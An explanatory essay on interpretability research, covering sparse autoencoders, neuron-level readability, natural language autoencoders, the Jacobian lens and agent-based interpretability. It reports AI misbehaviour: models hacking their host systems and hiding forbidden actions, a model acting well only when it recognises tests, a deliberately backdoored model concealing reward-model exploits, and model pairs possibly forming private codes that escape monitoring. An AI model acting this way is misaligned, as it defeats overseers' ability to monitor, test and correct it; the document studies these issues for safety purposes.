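In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from the same model, changing only the random numbers that training started from. In one case, with dictionaries of 131,000 entries, only about 30% of the features appeared in both. The Human Genome Project would have had a serious problem if two centres sequencing the same DNA had agreed on only 30% of the bases. Another group that year trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, much as Sean Eddy had suggested putting random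 DNA into a cell. Several standard quality scores did not reliably distinguish these dictionaries from those of trained networks, although some features in the trained networks clearly reflected something that training had produced.

### What defenders of the method replied

Probes need labelled examples, so they can only find what somebody has already thought to look for. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are a good tool for discovering unknown concepts but the wrong tool for acting on known ones. If they are right, the DeepMind team and the probing study tested sparse autoencoders on a task they are not best suited to.

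Some examples support it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists earlier work that used the features to remove a bias from a classifier and to find undesirable features in a model that had learned to rate answers. Researchers also used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to find the circuit behind Amodei's example of Dallas and Austin. But most of the listed successes are single cases, and the comparisons with simpler methods varied in quality. The paper also tests autoencoders for finding flaws in datasets, which is a kind of discovery, and reports similar results without them.

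Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders. Astral Codex Ten describes how the company's researchers studied cases in which Claude Mythos, a 2026 model, tried to hack the computer it was running on. They found active features for security risks, unsafe code and persistence after failure. When they suppressed the first two, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using those features to recognise what it shouldn't do.

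This is useful partial evidence, but it is far from reliable detection. The researchers learned something they would have got wrong if they had relied on the features' names alone. Nanda had written in reply to Bushnaq that nobody knew how to evaluate the quality of a sparse autoencoder, and guessed that the method could be useful anyway. Two years later that still seems about right. DeepMind's team gave lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders in response to the negative results, an early step in its change of strategy.

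### Goodfire's claim that the premise was wrong

Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition, so if networks barely use it, researchers mostly don't need them. Cammarata made this argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. He had helped find the original evidence for superposition in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1.

The best-known example was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both. The second example was a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They assumed that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata re-examined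 the circuit and found that no later neuron uses that combination. He knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

He then retrained InceptionV1 with improvements that engineers had since developed for other reasons, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost zero to at least 99%. He also trained versions of different sizes, the largest 300 times as big as the smallest. The small networks used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger networks divided them up. Superposition suggests that a network with too few neurons will instead start to mix unrelated things.

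This is the best part of his case, because the two theories predict different things, but Anthropic's researchers noticed a possible weakness in 2022. They had changed the mathematical function inside each neuron of a language model, and the share of readable neurons rose from about 35% to 60%. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* warns that the change may have hidden other features and made them even harder to find, so readable neurons do not by themselves rule out features spread across many neurons. The researchers took their results as moderate evidence for superposition.

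For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. An automated study he started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata thinks that neurons often grow by "recursive generalization", adding related uses during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who had seen only the finished neuron might have called it polysemantic. He watched the change happen, which makes the connection more convincing. But a patient investigator can find some link between almost any two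 things, so 90% would be unremarkable if "one job" were defined loosely enough.

Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that shows the problem. It is active in text on two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". Researchers would therefore say the neuron has two functions if they looked at what activates it, but only one if they looked at how it affects the output.

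### The companion paper's tests

Writing a description first and then testing it protects against finding links after the fact. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, did this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper of 10 November. They listed three ways neurons could have turned out to be hopeless units of study: neurons might matter only in groups, they might respond strongly to a range of inputs that no short description covers, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict anything.

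On the first, the model kept most of its ability when the researchers silenced the weakest activations. The neurons had most of their influence in the top or bottom 3% of their range. On the second, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were polysemantic.

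On the third, the researchers used the AI agents' descriptions both to predict a neuron's activity and to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. The second result is more persuasive than the 95% accuracy in telling texts that activate a neuron from random ones, because a description has to be quite precise to be used this way.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools and was talking to OpenAI about a sale or partnership around this time, so it has an interest in these findings. But its interest has not always favoured neurons. Sequoia Capital promoted the company's "breakthrough results in resolving superposition through sparse autoencoders". Goodfire admitted in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, an early account of its own autoencoders, that the theory behind them was still largely an intuition, with limited evidence outside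 toy models.

The better answer to the suspicion of bias is that other groups have reported similar results. Shone and Dunlap did their study at Anthropic. In November 2025, almost a year before Cammarata's essay, researchers at Transluce showed that circuits built from neurons could be as small and accurate as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

### Objections from critics

Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch. Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

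Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are less contradictory than they look, because the 90% refers to the main functions of separate parts. Someone could know all of those functions and still be unable to explain how the parts produce an answer. Biologists were in that position with many genes in 2003. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

The most detailed challenge came from an anonymous group, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Tigges and colleagues had studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few small blocks of neurons out of many. When they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the chosen blocks, prediction error rose by 2.9%. The anonymous group used 2.9% as a limit and measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models needed to stay within it.

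| Model family | Sizes tested (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons a model needed fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, so larger models are sparser in that sense. But 286,000 neurons for one token is far too many for a person to read, whereas Gao and colleagues' quotation circuit has 12 nodes. The critics also found that Goodfire's model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, once they included a block that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched, which processes every token.

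In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the apparent tidiness came from the router, which sorts tokens before they reach any neuron. The group has not yet checked this for Goodfire's model, and doubts that it would apply in the same way. None of these measurements contradicts the claim that a typical neuron has one main function, which the group plans to test next. But they do suggest that most of the work of explanation would remain even if neurons were readable.

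Other evidence points to a mixture of the two views. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports clear examples of both single-meaning neurons and features in superposition in language models. Early layers tended to represent features with combinations of neurons, while middle layers had some neurons that seemed dedicated to one feature. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept consistently responded to others too, but different concepts tended to produce different strengths of activation, with little overlap. If that holds generally, Goodfire's focus on the strongest activations would make neurons look more specific to one concept than they are over their whole range.

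The pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) praises the work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs. The critic also notes that interpretability was supposed to help anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

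### What a tenfold budget in 2024 would have bought

If a funder had multiplied the money for sparse autoencoders by ten in the summer of 2024, when the results on Claude and GPT-4 were new, the teams would very likely have built bigger dictionaries. They had a tool that worked, a metric to improve and an obvious next step.

By a rough calculation, all the chips in the illustrative $10 billion budget could have trained a dictionary of a billion features for one layer in less than three days. If the layer has 10,000 activations, the dictionary has about 2 × 10¹³ weights, and training it on 40 billion tokens, the number OpenAI used, takes about 5 × 10²⁴ calculations. A dictionary of a trillion features would have taken about seven years for one layer of one model, and the company would have replaced that model long before then. Larger dictionaries also need more data, so both times are probably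 underestimates.

The billion-feature dictionary would surely have covered more of London's boroughs and reconstructed the activations more accurately. But if *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* is right, it might have been no better at detecting harmful prompts, and a funder tracking the reconstruction error would still have seen steady progress. By 2025 the programme would also have hired several hundred people for their skill with sparse autoencoders, and few of them would have wanted to show that a simple probe worked better.

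However, more money for open releases might well have produced the negative results on sparse autoencoders some months earlier. The researchers who reported those results used dictionaries from Gemma Scope, which only a rich laboratory could have made. If DeepMind had not paid for the dictionaries and given them away, outsiders would have found it much harder to run fair tests, and defenders of the method could have kept blaming bad results on small or badly trained dictionaries.

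The tests were cheap, since a linear probe costs almost nothing to train. But until early 2025, the field had too few people looking hard for a simple method that could beat sparse autoencoders. Five researchers working on this for a year would have cost about $2.5 million at the illustrative salary. They could have started before Gemma Scope was released, because Anthropic's 2023 model was small enough for a university to copy.

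It's less clear that money could have made researchers return to neurons sooner. Anthropic's 2022 experiment had already shown that a network's design affects how readable its neurons are, and a funder could have paid people to follow that up while others trained autoencoders. But Tigges and colleagues relied on AI agents to study large numbers of neurons, and the agents of 2024 were not good enough for that.

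A tenfold increase in funding would probably have deepened the commitment to sparse autoencoders, unless the funder had reserved part of it for people trying to beat them. With the budget they had, DeepMind's researchers published evidence against their own method about eight months after Gemma Scope. They could change course more easily than ITER's members could have changed their magnets, because they had no partners to persuade and no contract to deliver a billion features.

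A funder who wants to spend a billion dollars on studying neurons now is in much the same position as the funder of 2024. The early results are striking, but most of them come from people who believe in the approach, and no independent test of Cammarata's 90% figure has appeared yet.

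## The laboratories' move away from full explanation

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up full explanation as its main aim in December 2025, less than a year after publishing its negative results on sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Both teams belong to rich companies, and few outsiders have as much computing power or can study a leading model's internals. Their decisions are therefore useful evidence about whether a lack of money held back full explanation, though they can be interpreted in more than one way.

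### What Google DeepMind decided

After several years of work, Nanda and colleagues still thought complete reverse-engineering was far out of reach. The results that had helped with safety came from a very incomplete understanding of the models. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda earlier in 2025, summed up Nanda's view of the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

Rapid progress in AI had also given the team more urgent problems. Their main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted it while the model worked, the rate rose to about 8%. This method did not require finding a circuit. Nanda opened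 *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, with the same case.

The team now ties its projects to proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for its actual goals. Nanda and colleagues think the team lost much of 2024 by working without them. It had judged sparse autoencoders by how well they rebuilt activations from a few dictionary entries, but couldn't say how small the error had to be for a dictionary to be useful. In the six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, the team learned little about whether the method could produce a readable version of any activation, which was why it had adopted the method.

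Nanda and colleagues still recommend basic research driven by curiosity, provided that researchers set a time limit and check the result on a proxy task at the end. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or training a linear probe, and inventing new ones only when those fail. They admit that full explanation might work "with time and investment".

One commenter on the announcement objected that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for using them, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only work that would be useful within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The history of sparse autoencoders mostly supports DeepMind's position, since a proxy task would have exposed the method's weaknesses sooner. But a proxy task can only test an existing method, and doesn't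 help researchers find the theory that critics say the field lacks.

### What Anthropic decided

Lindsey's reasons have more to do with the company's present needs. Developers have usually watched for misbehaviour by reading a model's answers and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before answering, but this is becoming less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

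Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find out why, investigators often need to know what the model was representing when it acted, and interpretability researchers are the obvious people to ask. The team now favours work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its two practical priorities are detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

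Lindsey also says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going well. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

The team will continue basic research on how models think and on how training in one situation affects behaviour in others. It also published work in the older style as recently as August 2026. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines one reason why even a perfect list of features might leave a network hard to read. In the earlier example of three features stored in two dimensions, multiplying the direction of feature 1 by that of feature 2 gives −½, so anyone reading the weights sees a connection between them that is of no use to the network. In a large model,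 such accidental connections could greatly outnumber the real ones. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer model and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether the effect helps.

### Turning activations into text

Much of Anthropic's confidence in plain-language tools comes from natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in a few paragraphs of English instead of dictionary entries. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

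Researchers build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Anthropic's reason for using the second copy is that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't check a description directly, but they can check whether it contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

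Training goes as follows:

1. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, writes summaries of many short texts. Both copies practise on these summaries, paired with the activations that the texts produce.
2. The researchers run the original model on new text and take an activation *h* from one of its middle or later layers.
3. The verbaliser writes a description, and the reconstructor turns it into an estimate *ĥ*.
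4. The description earns a reward of −|*h* − *ĥ*|², so the closer the estimate, the higher the reward. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that score well.
5. The researchers adjust the reconstructor to reduce its error, then return to step 2.

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

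Suppose, with invented numbers, that guessing the mean gives an error of 1.0. If the description "a story about horses" reduces the error to 0.5, its FVE is 0.5. If "a horse race on which the narrator has bet his savings" reduces it to 0.3, its FVE is 0.7, so training would favour this more specific description. The real autoencoders reached an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first step and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

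The reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. In early runs without the practice summaries, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code in the finished versions by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests the ordinary meaning carries most of the information. The researchers still expect that enough further training would produce a code.

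### What auditors found with it

The tool helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

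They also measured how often the model suspected a test without saying so. For each conversation, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and counted the conversation if any of the descriptions referred to being tested. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its written output. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions (2 of 50), and both were about designing evaluations. When the researchers rewrote the test questions to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried.

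These rates are useful for comparing tests but not for estimating how strongly the model suspects anything. On one evaluation, which gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, apparently because 50 tokens were too few to include any from the relevant passage.

The most demanding trial used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted fault. The model's training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of the biases, such as a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI auditor had to discover the cause. With a natural language autoencoder, the auditor could succeed without seeing any training data, which no earlier tool had reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders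 didn't reliably help in any condition.

These results are strong partial evidence, but they don't yet amount to reliable detection. When the auditor could search only the early training data, it found the documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder also didn't help the auditor find significantly more of the odd behaviours. A version trained on a later layer produced no mention of reward models, and an auditor investigating an unknown fault wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers had also changed the marking scheme to count evidence from inside the model, which is reasonable but favours tools of this kind. Finally, a trial on one faulty model can't measure the rate of false alarms.

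### Fluent text that may be wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that verbalisers often make things up, and that these false statements did not become rarer with training. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one verbaliser named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements were more often true if they concerned the general theme rather than details, or if they recurred across neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true statement usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular statement was true.

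All of these checks concern the text the model was reading, which the researchers could read themselves. They have no such record for checking a statement like "the model suspects a test". The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it might guess what a model in that position would plausibly be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that it has less opportunity to guess because it receives one activation rather than the whole conversation, but one activation may be enough for a good guess.

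Editing a description gives a better test. While the model was writing a rhyming couplet, the description included a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to fit a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, the couplet changed as they intended. In another test, they replaced "reward" with "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that secretly rewarded even numbers, and the model more often gave the odd number the user had asked for. The model therefore uses some of the information in the descriptions. Researchers would have to repeat such tests for every statement that matters.

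A forum critic complains in *the pragmatic interpretability trap* that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a particular explanation. One response is to give up explanations and produce something easier to check. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write passages that strongly activate a given direction in another model. Anyone can run a passage through that second model and measure how strongly it activates the direction. On Qwen3.6-27B, Feng's passages activated 89% of the sparse autoencoder features tested, and they matched new activations better than passages from a natural language autoencoder. But the reader still has to interpret the passages. If every passage for a direction mentions a river, the direction might represent rivers, water or geography.

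### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's other new tool gives single words, and it is simpler. With the Jacobian lens, researchers look for words that an activation makes the model more disposed to say, even if it never says them. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the measurement as a nudge to one layer, followed by a record of how the last layer moves. Averaged over many texts and positions, the responses form a matrix *J*. For an activation *h* in that layer,

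word scores = *U* × *J* × *h*

where *U* is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its last layer into scores for the next word. The words with the highest scores are the reading.

Anthropic found that these words often name concepts the model is reasoning with. If "France" appears, for instance, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked this set of representations, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost its more advanced reasoning abilities. A monitor that reads only these words would therefore miss most of what the model does, though it might still catch the deliberate planning that worries developers most.

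The average in *J* gives every position the same weight, and some positions contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted the activations into clusters, calculated a separate matrix for each and combined the matrices, giving little weight to the bad clusters. The new version was better at showing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They describe it as an early result, like something a colleague might mention at a laboratory meeting.

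### How far the methods go at present

Researchers at Anthropic did most of this work on their own models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey that Barez, Wu and colleagues published in November 2026, takes a broader view. They think behavioural tests and safety training can fail against a model that deceives its developers, so in principle developers need tools that look inside the model. But they say it isn't clear that current methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods miss.

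In their survey, Barez and colleagues also warn against inferring too much from finding information in a network. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers trained many probes that could recover grammar or sentence length from a layer's activations, which showed that the information was present but not that the network used it. The same caution applies to text from a verbaliser. Barez and colleagues say the risks of interpretability include false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding, tools that fail once a model is in use, and the diversion of resources from other safety work. They count evaluation, scaling and transfer to new kinds of network among the unsolved problems. A funder can't assume that any of today's methods is ready for large-scale production.

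### Gao's case for carrying on

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI gave his personal opinion that researchers should not give up on full explanation. His first argument is that real understanding makes faults much easier to find. A programmer can learn a little from each run by adding print statements to faulty code, but can discover several wrong assumptions at once by using a debugger to see the program's internal state. His second argument is that future AI will probably be very different from today's, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working.

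Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress towards full explanation. They can replace a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations, or disable everything outside a proposed circuit, and see how much performance drops. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he knows, so the field uses weaker tests and should keep making them stricter.

The best support for the first argument is his own group's bracket circuit, which correctly predicted an error. Ordinary models made the same error, which slightly supports the second argument, but nobody has shown that such an explanation carries over from one generation of leading models to the next.

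The argument about measurement is less convincing. A test on which everything scores zero can't show which of two methods is better, and the weaker tests could mislead researchers, as reconstruction error did at DeepMind. Gao's tests, however, check explanations against the model's performance, so an impressive but useless dictionary is less likely to pass them.

As evidence of progress, he compares his group's recent circuits with a 2022 circuit from an ordinary language model. The 2022 circuit has more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, while some of the recent ones, for behaviour of roughly similar complexity, have only half a dozen channels and neurons. He concedes that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his group trained new models to be readable instead of explaining an existing one. His next goal is a readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

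The computing for that goal would use little of the illustrative $10 billion budget. OpenAI estimated that GPT-1 took roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ calculations to train. Even if a sparse version needed 1,000 times as many, the chips in that budget could do them in a little over an hour. The labour might cost more. If the model had 100,000 circuits (an invented number) and each took a researcher-day, the work would take 400 person-years and cost $200 million in salaries. But the group's method isn't ready for work on this scale. Gao says that neurons and connections chosen at random from his models are generally much less readable than those in the circuits his group has isolated.

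A reader of Gao's essay raised a more basic objection. No person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and even a perfect answer to a single question requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model would overturn it. Some parts of a model also compensate when researchers switch off others, which makes the effect of any one part hard to measure. The reader wondered how researchers who settle for good but uncertain answers would differ from the pragmatists. One answer is that they would still aim to cover the whole model, which would matter if the fault was somewhere nobody had thought to look.

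### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should stop trying to explain AI from its smallest parts up. They point to a decade of methods that looked promising and then disappointed. In one example, DeepMind researchers worked out how the model Chinchilla picks the letter of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, but the explanation held only partly when they replaced the usual letters with random ones.

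Hendrycks and Hiscott think this was predictable, and Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" in a comment on DeepMind's announcement. Brains and weather systems are complex, and scientists don't explain them by following each neuron or molecule. A model that fills a terabyte may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start by finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then use those patterns to monitor or control the model.

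The record is poor, but it comes from a small field that had little money for most of the decade, and some of the failures were specific to particular tools. Cammarata now says that researchers can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. If independent groups confirm this, one important step will have been much easier than Hendrycks and Hiscott expected.

Their premise about complexity is stronger, at least for a single reader. A terabyte of plain text would take about 1,300 years to read nonstop at 250 words a minute, and an explanation a thousand times shorter would still take more than a year. But no engineer can recite a whole modern operating system either. Engineers divide it into parts with limited connections, so each of them can look up one part without reading the rest. The length of the explanation therefore matters less than whether a network divides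 in this way. Gao's circuits divide this way because his group trained the models to have few connections. The evidence from ordinary models is less encouraging, since some of them need hundreds of thousands of neurons for each token even after researchers remove the weakest ones.

The laboratories' recent successes support the preference for top-down methods. Subtracting a direction for test awareness is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, and neither the Jacobian lens nor a natural language autoencoder requires tracing circuits. These successes show that top-down methods produce useful results sooner, but not that bottom-up methods will never work.

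### Was money the limit?

On one reading of the two decisions, a lack of money was never the problem. With a larger budget in 2024, DeepMind's team would still not have known what reconstruction error to aim for. Nanda and colleagues also urged more researchers, in universities as well as companies, to take the pragmatic approach. They would hardly have done so if they thought companies' impatience was the only problem with full explanation.

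On the other reading, companies with urgent problems won't pay for science that may take ten years. Lindsey's announcement fits this reading better. Anthropic's models had broken into real systems, the company needed investigators, and a horizon of 6 to 18 months rules out most basic research, however promising. DeepMind's admission that full explanation might work with more time and investment is also consistent with this reading. If it is right, the case for public funding is stronger, because governments have long paid for research that companies find too slow.

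Some companies will evidently still pay for the older kind of research when it looks promising enough. Gao's research took place at OpenAI, which faces the same pressures as its rivals, and investors have backed Goodfire. But Goodfire also sells a product, so its funding doesn't show that investors would pay for an explanation with no customers.

Many researchers also expect very powerful AI within a few years. If they are right, a result in 2036 may come too late no matter who pays for it, and a government that shares their forecast has the same reason as Anthropic to prefer quick results. The argument for public money therefore depends partly on the funder expecting powerful AI to take longer, or wanting to be prepared in case it does.

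The companies' records would help show which reading is right. If Anthropic and DeepMind rejected proposals for taking too long, even though their researchers rated them highly, the limit was impatience. If researchers had stopped making such proposals, or had run out of good ones while money was available, the limit was a shortage of ideas. It would also help to know whether people who leave for posts with secure funding return to full explanation or continue with pragmatic work. Outsiders have no systematic data on any of this.

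A funder could get better evidence from an experiment. It could invite ten qualified groups to explain one small open model as completely as they can over five years. A lottery would give half of the groups $1 million a year and the other half $5 million a year. Each year, outside examiners would apply the tests for full explanation to behaviours that the groups had not chosen.

If the richer groups explained much more of the model, money would matter. If all ten got stuck at about the same point, more funding for the same kind of work would probably achieve little until someone had a better idea. The experiment would cost $150 million, or 1.5% of the illustrative budget. At $500,000 per researcher, it could employ up to 60 people. That may be nearly a third of the field, so the funder might have to train some of them first.

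## Using AI agents as interpretability researchers

An experiment that needs nearly a third of the field's researchers would be hard to staff. AI agents may ease the shortage. These are language models that can run experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. Funders pay for their work as computing time, and can buy twice as much of it without driving up salaries.

Agents can already explain features at low prices. In the forum post *Automating interpretability with agents*, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, explained sparse autoencoder features for between $0.39 and $1.70 each. At the illustrative salary of $500,000 a year, $1.70 pays for about 24 seconds of a researcher's time. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 neurons, so at the same prices agents could describe all of them for roughly $180,000 to $780,000. Goodfire's *You and Your Research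 Agent* describes the hope that companies will be able to use computing power to make models more interpretable, with roughly predictable results. If that happens and the explanations are right, interpretability would look much more like DNA sequencing.

### How an agent investigates a component

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it circuits that people had already located. One of the circuits helps a small language model to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", and the agent had to work out what each attention head in the circuit contributes. It went round the following loop:

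1. It looks at the results so far. At the start these show which words the head attends to in ten example sentences, and which words the model is leaning towards at that layer.
2. It writes down three to five explanations that would fit, such as that the head looks for the name that occurs only once.
3. It writes new sentences that should separate the explanations. In one it replaced giving with talking, to see whether the head depends on the verb. In another it mentioned the same person twice, to see whether the head follows the person or the position in the sentence.
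4. It intervenes by copying the head's output from one sentence into the model's processing of another. Suppose that the model prefers "Mary" to "John" by a score of 3.0, and that the score falls to 0.5 after the swap. The head then carries much of the information about who gets the drink.
5. It revises the explanations and starts again, or stops and writes a description with the main evidence for it.

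The agent needed 4.5 rounds and 14 experiments per component on average. Claude then grouped the components whose descriptions were similar.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the basic method at OpenAI. GPT-4 was given texts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. Given only this explanation and some text, it then predicted the activation at each word. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 meant a perfect prediction and 0 a useless one. OpenAI published an explanation and a score for every neuron in GPT-2.

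The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, as OpenAI admitted, and GPT-4's were worse than people's. But scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded, an early version of the agent's loop. They also rose when more capable models wrote the explanations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same explanations more strictly, checking whether a neuron fires on all the texts about its supposed concept and on no others, and whether changing the neuron changes how the model handles the concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

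A year later, Transluce's automated descriptions of the neurons in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct scored slightly higher than human-written ones on an automated measure (0.61 against 0.55).

By 2026 agents were choosing their own experiments. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, gave ten of them a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and asked for the one feature that best represents it among 131,072 in a Gemma Scope dictionary. The researchers scored the choice on three things and averaged them over 20 concepts. Rank measures how strongly the feature responds to the concept compared with all the others, with the experts' choice at 100. Selectivity measures how well it separates texts in Portuguese, say, from English texts about Portuguese. Steering measures what happens when researchers add the feature's direction to the model's activations. A judge rates from 0 to 4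 how far the output expresses the concept:

steering = 100 × (rating with the feature − best control rating) / 4

The controls are the unmodified model and the same model with a random direction added. If the feature does worse than a control, the score is zero.

| | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' features | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
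| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The agents were nearly as good as experts at finding a feature that correlates with a concept, but only about half as good at steering, which requires finding a feature that produces the concept. Scores rose with the models' general ability (a rank correlation of 0.8), so agents released since then would probably do better, though not necessarily at steering, where the tested agents were weakest.

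The most ambitious test came in November, when Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small networks and asked what the networks did. It named the right game for all four game-playing networks. honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, complained that readers could easily confuse different experiments. The networks that Astra identified by reading raw numbers had only about 17,000 to 24,000 weights. For larger language models, it wrote Python programs to do the analysis. Writing programs is a good way to study a network, but it makes the result less mysterious than it first sounds.

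### Are explanations scarce, or only methods that scale?

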